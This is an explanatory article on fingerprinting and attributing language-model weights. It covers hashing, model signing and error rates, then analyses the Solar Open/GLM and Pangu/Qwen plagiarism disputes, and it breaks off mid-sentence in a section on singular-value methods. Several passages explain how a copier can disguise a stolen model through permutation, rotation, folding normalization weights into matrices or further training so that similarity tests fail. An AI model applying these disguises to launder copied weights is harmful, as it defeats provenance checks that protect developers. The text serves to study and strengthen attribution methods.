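# Technical fingerprinting and attribution of AI model weights and outputs

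## What attribution has to show

Model attribution means establishing where a language model came from, or which model produced a given text. It is needed when a company suspects that a rival has released a copy of its model under a new name, when a model leaks, when a developer leaves out the credit that a licence requires, or when someone wants to know which system wrote a document. Most methods look for a fingerprint, which is a feature of the model or its output that unrelated models lack and that stays recognisable after other people have altered the model.

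*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. The head of the French developer Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model that a business partner's employee had made public. The same year, a team released Llama3-V, which derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. Both cases ended with an admission. When the accused party denies everything, attribution requires technical evidence, and it matters exactly what that evidence shows.

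### Weights, and what people do to them

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that it learned in training. A large model has many billions of them, which software keeps in tables, or tensors. To produce text, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers that combine them with the weights, and ends with one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The software then picks the likeliest token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

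P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the weights. An investigator with access to the weights (white-box access) can compute all of these probabilities exactly. One who can only send prompts and read replies (black-box access) sees only tokens sampled according to them. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which gives an intermediate level of access.

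A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and people who get hold of one often change it. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face at 99.6% by 2025. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, and it usually changes each weight only slightly. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with three models that others had fine-tuned from it and found that the differences clustered around zero. Models from the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which have almost the same architecture but were trained separately, differed from Llama-3.1-8B far more widely. However, the same paper reports a standard deviation of 0.015 to 0.05 for the weights of base models and up to 0.02 for the shifts from fine-tuning, so at the upper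 end a shift can be as large as the weight it changes.

Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. In the common 4-bit scheme that Liu and Tsai (2026) describe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short whole-number code for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0234 gets the code 2 and comes back as 0.02.

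Merging combines two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their weights position by position, so the result has more than one parent. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can also permute it by swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections. This moves the weights to different positions without changing what the model computes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and permutation as the common ways to disguise a model taken without permission, all of which keep most of its abilities.

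Distillation, by contrast, trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs without copying the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, perhaps in a different number and arrangement. Unless the student also started from the teacher's checkpoint, comparing the two sets of weights should reveal no link between them, however much the student learned. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, loosely groups distillation with fine-tuning and quantization as a technique "altering a previous model artifact".

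### Five questions

People who ask where a model came from may have any of these in mind:

1. Is this the same file as that one? Answering takes white-box access to the suspect file, plus either the original or a trustworthy record of its hash (a short code that a later passage explains).
2. Does this model descend from that one, in the sense that somebody made its weights by altering the other's? The most direct evidence is white-box, from both models. Black-box tests exist, but they have to infer descent from replies.
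3. Which model wrote this text? The investigator needs the text and either a secret key or writing samples from the candidate models. Nobody's weights are strictly necessary.
4. Did the developer train this model on that one's outputs? Weights are of little use here, for the reason just given. The evidence lies in how the student replies, in the probabilities it assigns, and in the teacher's records of who sent it prompts.
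5. Who released it? This is a question about people and accounts. Neither white-box nor black-box access to the model will settle it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds a question to the second, about how a model has been modified since its release. A test may well identify the model's ancestor without revealing the steps in between.

A test result may also support any of three findings, which people in disputes tend to confuse. The weakest is that two models are similar. Similarity can come from shared training data, a shared design or convention, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that similar internal representations do not by themselves prove that one model inherited weights from another. A stronger finding is that one model descends from the other. A similarity score cannot show which model is the descendant, because if A resembles B,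 then B resembles A. The third finding is that someone broke a rule, which also depends on a licence, a contract or a law. Descent alone does not establish a breach, since most fine-tuned models on Hugging Face descend from another model, often as the original developers intended. In the Llama3-V case, the complaint concerned the missing credit.

The easiest way to learn a model's lineage is to read what its uploader wrote. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations between a model and its base: finetune, quantized, merge and adapter (a small set of extra weights that works on top of an unchanged model). The site infers the relation, or the uploader can set it. Lan and colleagues checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model in only 25.8%. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Uploaders also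 copy these fields from other people's pages or edit them so that they no longer show the true lineage. A person who wants to pass off a copy as original work can leave the field blank.

### Hashes

The first question, whether two files are the same, has an almost perfect test. A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The usual choice, SHA-256, pads the file and cuts it into 64-byte blocks. It starts from a fixed 256-bit value and mixes each block into that value in turn, using 64 rounds of simple bit operations. The final value is the digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Anyone who runs the function on the same bytes gets the same digest, but even a small change to the file produces a very different one. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, for example, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

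NIST, the US standards agency, calls hash functions such as SHA-256 secure because it is computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same digest, or a message that matches a given digest. So if a suspect file and an original have the same SHA-256 digest, they are for practical purposes the same file. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that each large file has a small pointer file, which holds the large file's SHA-256 digest as its identifier. An investigator can therefore compare two digests without handling the weights.

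Wang and colleagues hashed 5,688,779 model files on Hugging Face and found that 1,182,818 were exact duplicates of others. About a third of all repositories held at least one duplicate. Many came from users who had re-uploaded popular base models unchanged. A matching hash does not show which copy came first or whether the second uploader had permission.

A mismatch between two files' digests is almost no evidence that the models have separate origins. Wang and colleagues note that changing one weight out of billions from 1.000 to 1.001 flips about five bits in the stored number. The hash function is designed to spread any such change, so roughly half of the digest's 256 bits flip too, and the new digest is no closer to the old one than a random file's digest would be. Saving the model at another precision changes practically every byte. In safetensors, a common format for weights, the file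 opens with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers rewrites both parts. Two files can even hold identical weights and have different digests, because a header may end in padding spaces, according to the format's documentation on docs.rs.

One repair is to hash each tensor separately, as Wang and colleagues do to save storage. If someone fine-tunes only some layers, the tensors in the other layers still match exactly. If fine-tuning changes every tensor, this method fails too.

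Another is to repeat the alteration. Quantization is a mechanical procedure, so an investigator who suspects that a small file is a quantized copy of a known model could quantize the known model in the same way and compare digests. Liu and Tsai checked whether the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, the usual format for quantized models that people run on their own computers, recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the published file bit for bit. None of the 198 repositories in scope passed, because none recorded the software environment.

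An Apple M4 machine and an x86 Linux machine quantized the same weights with the same recipe but produced different bytes in three of four formats. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single operation, which rounds slightly differently. When two candidate scales for a block are nearly tied, that difference can change which scale is selected, and therefore the block's codes. So two people can honestly quantize the same model and get files with unrelated digests. Liu and Tsai also showed that the obstacle to reproducing a file is mostly missing documentation. For four repositories that published their other inputs, they supplied the right compiler setting and, where necessary, the exact format of each tensor. Seven of eight files then matched bit for bit on x86.

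Doing the same for fine-tuning is usually impossible, because an outsider would need the data, its order, the random seeds and much else. *Training Leaves Traces* mentions an older proposal, proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps a transcript of the training run for later checking, but models already in circulation don't have one. A cryptographic hash can therefore confirm that a file is a copy of one on record, but cannot identify a derivative.

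(Some papers use "model hashing" for something else. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) discusses short codes, computed from features of the weights, that stay the same under light pruning or fine-tuning. Those are similarity measures, and they can be wrong in the ways that similarity measures are wrong.)

### Signed model files

A digest does not identify its author unless it is signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open standard for signing models. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, writes the digests into a list, and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds. A user who downloads the model checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes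 the digests from the files on disk and compares them with the list. The check fails if any digest does not match.

A verifier also needs to know whose key made the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes one solution, in which the signer logs in with an existing identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into a public log, where a company can spot signatures an insider has made in its name without authority. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

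CoSAI describes a signature as a claim that the model has a certain digest, came from a certain process or has a certain property, "as attested by identity A". This partly answers the fifth question, who released the model, but it is weaker evidence of where the model came from. CoSAI argues that signing protects intellectual property, since a stranger cannot release a model as producer B's work if B signs everything it makes. In the typical dispute, however, the stranger alters B's model and releases it as the stranger's own, with a valid signature. Liu and Tsai describe the same gap for quantized files, since the person who quantizes a model is usually not the person who signed the original, and a signature on the quantized file does not link it to the original.

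CoSAI's remedy is a chain of signatures, in which everyone who modifies a model signs the new version and refers back to the old one. Such a chain would be good evidence of lineage if every signer were honest, but someone with a reason to hide an ancestor model will not record it. Sharif's draft specification for signing models leaves fingerprinting, watermarking and behavioural checks out of scope because they "operate at a different layer".

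### Four kinds of evidence that can survive alteration

Four families of methods attempt what hashes cannot do. Weight similarity methods search the weights for numerical patterns that persist through further training, which requires white-box access. An embedded fingerprint is a secret response or pattern that the owner trains into a model before release, so that, for example, an odd question draws an answer no other model would give. An output watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text that a detector with the right key can find. Behavioural signatures are recognisable patterns that occur naturally in a model's text or output probabilities, which an investigator can collect through black-box access and compare with those of known models.

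*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers say "instructional fingerprinting" and others "backdoor watermarking" for the same technique, which uses secret triggers. More useful than these labels is the paper's distinction between methods that use a key and methods that rely on intrinsic fingerprints, which nobody planted. Embedded fingerprints and output watermarks use a key, so the owner must have set them up before the dispute began. Weight similarity and behavioural signatures rely on intrinsic fingerprints, so they can be applied to any model after the fact, but their conclusions are probabilistic.

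### Error rates

An attribution test can wrongly flag an unrelated model or miss a true derivative. Suppose a method scores each suspect model from 0 to 1 for its similarity to an original. To calibrate it, a tester scores 200 models known to be unrelated to the original and 50 known to descend from it, then decides to flag every model that scores above 0.80. Four of the unrelated models and 45 of the derivatives score above that threshold. The false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models wrongly flagged, is 4/200, or 2%. The detection rate, the share of true derivatives caught, is 45/50, or 90%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 might leave one unrelated model and 35 derivatives above it, for a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 70%. The two rates should be reported together because a tester can improve either one by worsening the other.

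Suppose a new suspect scores 0.91, and one of the 200 unrelated models scored that high or higher. The p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would score at least that high by chance. The usual estimate adds the suspect to both counts, which gives (1 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 1%. The probability that the suspect is unrelated is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test and how many other models the tester tried first.

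With 200 reference models, this kind of counting cannot yield a p-value below 1/201, about 0.5%. A claim of one in a million needs a different basis, typically a mathematical argument about how likely a chance match is. Keyed methods suit such an argument because their designer chose the secret at random. Thresholds for intrinsic fingerprints are mostly empirical. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on such thresholds, and notes that some pick the most similar model from a list of candidates. Such a method will name a source even when the true one is not on the list.

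Published figures need care for the same reason. Wang and colleagues sort models into families by counting how many bits differ per weight, and report 93.5% accuracy. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so this figure alone does not show how many unrelated models the method would wrongly flag. The choice of unrelated models matters just as much. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* requires a good fingerprint to give low similarity for unrelated models even when they share the original's architecture, and these are the hard cases. If the 200 models in the example all had other architectures, the 2% would be a poor guide to how often the test wrongly flags unrelated models with the same architecture as the original.

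## A misleading similarity score in the Solar Open and GLM dispute

In January 2026, a public dispute in South Korea centred on one similarity score. It concerned Solar Open 100B, a language model that the startup Upstage had entered in a government programme for independent AI models. According to the Korean technology news site DigitalToday, the Ministry of Science and ICT wanted models that domestic teams had designed and pre-trained themselves, "from scratch". A fine-tuned version of an overseas model would not qualify, however well it performed.

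### The accusation and the reply

Upstage presented Solar Open on 30 December 2025. Two days later Ko Seok-hyun, head of another Korean startup, Sionic AI, wrote that the model appeared to be a copied and fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had compared the two models' normalization weights and found a similarity of 96.8% in certain parts.

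Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied on 2 January at a session in Seoul. About 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online, according to DigitalToday. Kim showed training logs and checkpoints, and argued that the normalization weights of separately trained language models naturally score as similar on Ko's measure.

Ko deleted the report and made a different claim. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Ko later posted that the two models' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) had virtually the same distribution. Ko attributed this to near-identical designs and training code, and complained that Upstage had not disclosed where the code came from. This complaint was about credit and no longer required any weights to have been copied. The embeddings were weak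 evidence of copying anyway, because two lists can have the same distribution even when their matching entries are unrelated, as when one list is shuffled.

Kim answered that major developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused Zhipu's. Upstage's inference code, which runs the finished model, included parts of a Hugging Face codebase whose licence lets anyone use it. Upstage had since updated the wording of its licence notice.

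Ko had apologised by 3 January. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* quotes Ko accepting that cosine similarity between layer values is a poor basis for concluding that two models share weights.

### Why unrelated models score so high

Between steps, a language model rescales the list of numbers that it holds for each token, to keep the numbers in a manageable range. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, describe RMSNorm, the usual way of doing this in modern language models. It divides the list by its root mean square, then multiplies each number by a learned weight of its own:

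outputᵢ = γᵢ × xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The γs are the normalization weights, which Korean press reports call LayerNorm weights, after an older method with weights of the same kind. Developers commonly set every γ to 1 at the start of training. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a reanalysis the company published on GitHub, notes that in many models the γs stay mostly positive and close together after training, often roughly between 0 and 1.

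Cosine similarity treats each list of weights as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows. It multiplies the lists position by position, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For long vectors of random numbers that are as often negative as positive, it is usually close to 0, which may be why 96.8% looks damning. But if all the numbers are positive, the products summed to calculate it are also positive and can't cancel each other out.

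The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even though one rises where the other falls. The products of their matching entries add up to 0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99 = 2.98, and the squares in each list add up to 3.02, so the cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02.

The Pearson correlation coefficient uses the same formula after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. Both means here are 1.0, which leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1). The products now add up to −0.02 and the squares in each list to 0.02, so the correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. Nearly all of the 0.99 came from the entries in both lists being close to 1.

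It is possible to work out how high two completely unrelated lists should score. If they have the same mean m and the same standard deviation s, and their ups and downs have no connection, their cosine similarity is about

m² / (m² + s²)

This reaches 0.968 when s is about 18% of m, and 0.99 when s is about 10% of m. Ko's figure is therefore roughly what we would expect from two independent models whose normalization weights typically lie within about a fifth of their average. Sionic AI's reanalysis gives the earlier score as 0.99, while press reports gave it as 96.8%, but neither would be surprising for unrelated models.

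### Control pairs

Sionic AI recomputed the comparison with Pearson correlation, and added two pairs of models whose relationship was not in doubt:

| Comparison | Relationship | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | about 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | known relatives | about 1.0 |
| Control using Microsoft's Phi | unrelated | about 0.02 |

The known relative shows that the test can detect when models are related. Without it, 0.01 might mean that fine-tuning changes normalization weights so much that every derivative scores near zero. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report by Prime Intellect, states that the model was made by further training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, the version of GLM-4.5-Air before Zhipu's fine-tuning. That training included reinforcement learning on up to 512 GPUs, and the normalization weights still matched almost perfectly.

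The comparison with the unrelated model shows what score the test gives when neither model derives from the other. The original accusation lacked this control. If Ko had first run cosine similarity on a few pairs of unrelated models, the high scores would probably have revealed the problem.

Independent models should have a correlation near zero even when their designs are alike, because training starts from random numbers and nothing fixes which position in the list serves which function. Position 17 in one model therefore generally doesn't correspond to position 17 in another. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers, the length Solar Open uses, typically have a correlation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in either direction by chance. Both 0.01 and 0.02 are close to that size.

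One control of each kind is still very few. By the counting method in the previous section, a single unrelated model cannot give a p-value below 1/2, so the case against descent rests more on the argument about chance than on the Phi result. A better negative control would also share GLM's design. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that Upstage kept close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in one respect: each layer holds 128 small subnetworks, or experts, of which the model picks eight for each token, plus one that it always uses. (In another respect it departed from GLM-4.5, whose first layers have no such experts.)

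A true derivative can score well below 1. *Training Leaves Traces*, whose lineage test also centres the weights before comparing them, reports scores of 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 for three derivatives. Seven independent models all scored within 0.00005 of zero, and without that comparison the 0.336 would look like a weak result.

### How little of the model the test covers

Kim told the January session that the weights in question made up about 0.0004% of Solar Open. A rough calculation from the technical report gives the same figure. The model has 48 layers. If each layer has two normalization steps, as is common, these contain 2 × 48 × 4,096 = 393,216 weights in total, or about 0.0004% of the model's 102.6 billion.

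Kim then said that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko had not tested those weights. KoreaTechDesk, an English-language site about Korean startups, misreported 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched GLM's.

Normalization weights make up such a small share of the model that a low similarity score is as limited as evidence as a high one. Sionic AI concedes in its own reanalysis that these weights alone are not enough to decide where a model came from. They are also unusually easy to disguise. Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that in the common design where a matrix multiplication directly follows the normalization step, the γs add nothing to what the model can compute, because one can multiply them into the matrix. A copier could do this throughout the model and set every γ to 1, and the model would behave exactly as before, apart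 from rounding. Pearson correlation would then be undefined, because the γs wouldn't vary. Or the copier could permute the 4,096 positions, which would push the correlation towards zero.

A correlation of 0.01 rules out only a copy whose normalization weights had not been disguised or heavily retrained, though there is no sign that Upstage did either. INTELLECT-3 cannot show how the test would behave on a version of GLM trained further on trillions of new tokens. Stronger methods look at more of the model. For example, HuRef compares products of the large weight matrices, and REEF compares the models' internal representations.

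### What training records can prove

Comparing weights is also limited to testing the ancestors that somebody names, and a better formula would not change this. Even if Solar Open has no connection to GLM, it might descend from another model, which the programme's rule would also disallow. A complete training record that starts from random weights rules out every possible ancestor.

KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage's records showed a high initial loss that gradually fell, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with random weights spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary, which has 196,608 entries for Solar Open, so its loss should start near ln(196,608), or about 12.2. It should score about 25% on MMLU, which has four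 options per question. A fine-tuned copy would normally start with a much lower loss and a much higher score because it can already predict text.

Training that starts from copied layers can also begin with a high loss. Someone could take GLM's layers, attach a new vocabulary with random embeddings and continue training, though the loss would probably fall much faster than in a run from scratch. This possibility matters for Solar Open because its tokenizer differs from GLM's. Kim offered the tokenizer as evidence of independence. The two vocabularies share about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar Open's, while related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. But those entries are more than half of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000, and a new tokenizer is weak evidence of where the layers came from. Early checkpoints are better evidence. If the large matrices in the first checkpoint hold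 random numbers, and later checkpoints develop gradually from it, then the training did not start from copied layers.

All of this assumes that the records are genuine, but the accused company supplied them. Research on proof-of-learning transcripts addresses this problem. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) considers an adversary who has the finished weights and wants to fabricate a training history for them with less computation than real training would take. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that such forgeries remain possible.

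*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes several checks, including looking for odd jumps in the loss and measuring how far the weights move between checkpoints. The most demanding check is to repeat part of the run. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and tests whether the result is close to the next checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved between the two. This takes too much computation to do for more than a small part of the run. Upstage planned about three months of pre-training on 480 NVIDIA B200 chips, so repeating 1% of it would occupy the same machines for most of a day. The verifier would also need the training data.

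Solar Open very likely does not descend from GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage produced its records the day after the accusation, and faking consistent logs and checkpoints for a model of this size would take a lot of work. The near-zero correlation also supports this conclusion, and Ko withdrew the original claim. However, the public evidence falls short of an independent audit. The January session was a briefing, and a loss curve shown on a screen is far easier to fake than a stretch of training that an outsider can repeat.

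The ministry announced the results of its first evaluation on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that Upstage, LG AI Research and SK Telecom advanced to the second round. Naver Cloud was eliminated because it had used the weights of a vision encoder (the component that turns images into numbers) from Alibaba's Qwen. Establishing this did not require fingerprinting. The Asia Business Daily quotes the government's position that teams using open-source components must show that they reinitialized the weights and retrained them on their own data. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, objected to the rule itself, telling DigitalToday that national independence depends on the right to modify and run a model, wherever its weights came from.

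## Comparing weights after heavy retraining in the Pangu and Qwen dispute

Half a year before the Solar dispute, a group calling itself HonestAGI made a similar accusation against Huawei. This accusation is harder to test because the alleged copy has a different architecture from the alleged original and Huawei trained it on trillions of tokens. Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, reports that Huawei released the model, Pangu Pro MoE, on 30 June 2025. HonestAGI then posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on GitHub. In this paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues argue that Huawei started from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that Alibaba had already published, rather than from random weights. The paper lists six names and no affiliation other than HonestAGI.

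### Upcycling

The alleged method was upcycling. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model, like Solar Open or Pangu Pro MoE, replaces each layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately, with a set of small experts. To upcycle a dense model, a developer copies its attention matrices, fills the experts with copies or slices of its feed-forward weights, adds a router that assigns tokens to experts, and continues training. This produces a larger model with less computation than training one from scratch.

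According to Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the model has 72 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 64 experts, from which a router selects eight for each token, and four more that every token uses. Huawei pre-trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 of its own Ascend chips.

According to the report, Pangu has 48 layers, a width of 5,120 (the number of values that represent each token between layers), 40 query heads and eight key-value heads (the parallel units that make up attention). Qwen2.5-14B has the same layout. That fits the accusation, but Huawei's engineers say they simulated many candidate designs, with 40 to 64 layers and widths from 4,096 to 8,192, and chose the one that ran best on Ascend hardware. The size of Pangu's experts fits the accusation less well. Each expert is 1,344 units wide inside, while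 the feed-forward block of Qwen2.5-14B is 13,824 units wide, so a copier would have had to cut that block into slices.

### One number per matrix

HonestAGI concentrated on attention, since upcycling leaves its structure intact. Each attention layer has four matrices. The query and key matrices (Q and K) determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, the value matrix (V) determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix (O) writes the result back. For each matrix M in each layer l, Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of all its entries:

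σ(M, l) = std(all entries of M in layer l)

In Pangu, this reduces a Q matrix of about 26 million entries to one number. Repeating it for all 48 layers gives a curve for each type of matrix. They then subtracted each curve's mean, divided by its standard deviation, and computed the Pearson correlation between the matching curves of two models. The rescaling makes the plots easier to compare but cannot affect a Pearson correlation. Where two models had different numbers of layers, they stretched the shorter curve by linear interpolation.

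Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, with a mean of 0.927. The comparison pairs gave these results:

| Comparison | Relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | disputed | 0.927 |
| Pairs among twelve models | various | mostly 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pairs within the Qwen family | same developer | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Nemotron-70B-Instruct | fine-tuned | nearly identical curves |
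| Qwen2.5-7B and two reasoning models | fine-tuned | closely matching curves |
| Qwen-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | upcycled | strongly similar curves |

Yoon and colleagues also report that the feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have very similar curves, while the curves for Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, differ substantially.

These results justify a closer look at Pangu, but they are weak evidence of copying. If the layers' values were independent random numbers, two curves of 48 points would typically have a correlation of about 1/√48, or 0.14, positive or negative. HonestAGI mostly found 0.3 to 0.7, so the curves of many models must follow a common trend with depth. A shared trend can produce a high correlation by itself. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 6) have a correlation of 0.99 only because both rise steadily. The usual p-value for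 a correlation doesn't help, because it assumes the points are independent, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike.

The range within the Qwen family is a bigger problem for the accusation. Qwen models of different sizes have matrices of different shapes, so one cannot be a fine-tuned version of another, yet some pairs reach 0.9. A shared training recipe probably explains much of this. Yoon and colleagues write that the curves appear to encode training procedures and architectural designs. A Huawei team that followed Alibaba's recipe closely might therefore produce similar curves without using any of Alibaba's weights. The most useful control would have been an independent model with the same attention layout as Qwen2.5-14B, but the comparison did not include one.

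Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, warn that fingerprints of this kind may carry a risk of false positives. But when Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, ran the standard-deviation method on the LeaFBench benchmark, it identified 99.2% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. The statistic therefore usually separates related models from unrelated ones, but it is unclear whether it would do so for unrelated models as similar in design as Pangu and Qwen.

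### Huawei's denial

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said it had developed Pangu Pro MoE in-house and trained it from scratch on Ascend hardware, not by continuing to train another company's model. It acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code from other language models, and Zhang quotes the lab as saying that the source files carry the required copyright notices. Those notices don't address HonestAGI's accusation, which was about weights rather than code. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but the Wayback Machine has a copy.

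Besides claiming that Pangu descends from Qwen2.5-14B, Yoon and colleagues alleged plagiarism, copyright violation and fabrication in Huawei's technical report, and speculated about the company's motives. Correlations between weights cannot establish these additional claims. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model as long as they keep its notices. If Pangu descends from it, Huawei's statement that it trained Pangu from scratch is false and a notice may be missing, but the licence would have allowed the reuse itself.

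### Disguises that leave the output unchanged

A more convincing test would compare the matrices position by position, but a copier can change almost every number in a model without changing what it computes, for example by reordering its units. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a cosine-similarity measure from earlier work to a copy of Llama-2-7B with reordered units. The score fell to 0.39, although the copy behaves identically to the original.

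Another way is rotation. A model decides how much one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If the query is (3, 4) and the key is (2, 1), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), and the dot product is 4 + 6 = 10 again. In general, a copier can multiply the Q and K matrices by the same rotation R:

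(x W_Q R)(y W_K R)ᵀ = x W_Q R Rᵀ W_Kᵀ yᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

Here x and y represent the two tokens, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. R and Rᵀ cancel because R is a rotation and Rᵀ reverses it. In most current models, only some choices of R leave the output unchanged. These models encode word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on each token's position, and R must be compatible with those rotations.

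A copier can disguise a whole model by transforming its hidden state, the numbers that represent each token between layers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues prove that a copier can permute these numbers, flip their signs and multiply them all by a constant without changing the model's output, as long as the normalization weights and matrices are adjusted to match. Zhang and Goldstein allow any rotation of the hidden state. This works because, once the copier has multiplied the normalization weights into the next matrix, as in the Solar section, RMSNorm only rescales a vector to a fixed length, and rotation does not change a vector's length.

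The standard deviation of a matrix stays the same when the matrix is reordered, and nearly the same when it is rotated, but only because it discards almost all the information in the matrix. The methods below are designed to keep more of that information.

### Products and singular values

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *HuRef* (2024), look for combinations of matrices in which the disguises cancel. For a chosen set of tokens with embeddings X, they compute terms such as

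X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ  and  X W_V W_O Xᵀ

A rotation of the queries and keys cancels in the middle of the first product, as above. If the copier has also rotated the hidden state by U, then X becomes XU and W_Q becomes UᵀW_Q, so U and Uᵀ cancel too. The result is a table with one row and one column per token. The tokens are in the same order for both models, so an investigator can compare the two tables by cosine similarity.

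These products cancel out disguises applied to the weights, but training changes the products. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that HuRef is not robust to extensive further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes other changes to the weights that evade HuRef while preserving a model's output.

Wang, Ma and colleagues start from similar products in their method, GhostSpec, but keep only the singular values. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

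M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ contains only a list of stretching factors, the singular values, from largest to smallest. Rotating or permuting the inputs or outputs of M changes U or V but leaves Σ alone, so there is no need to work out what the copier did. GhostSpec takes the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O in every layer. It keeps the r largest, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and computes the mean squared difference between the two models:

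d = (1/r) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ,A − ŝᵢ,B)²

It averages d over the two products and over the layers. If one model has more layers than the other, an alignment procedure finds the cheapest way to pair them in order, with a penalty for skipping. The last step converts the average distance into a score:

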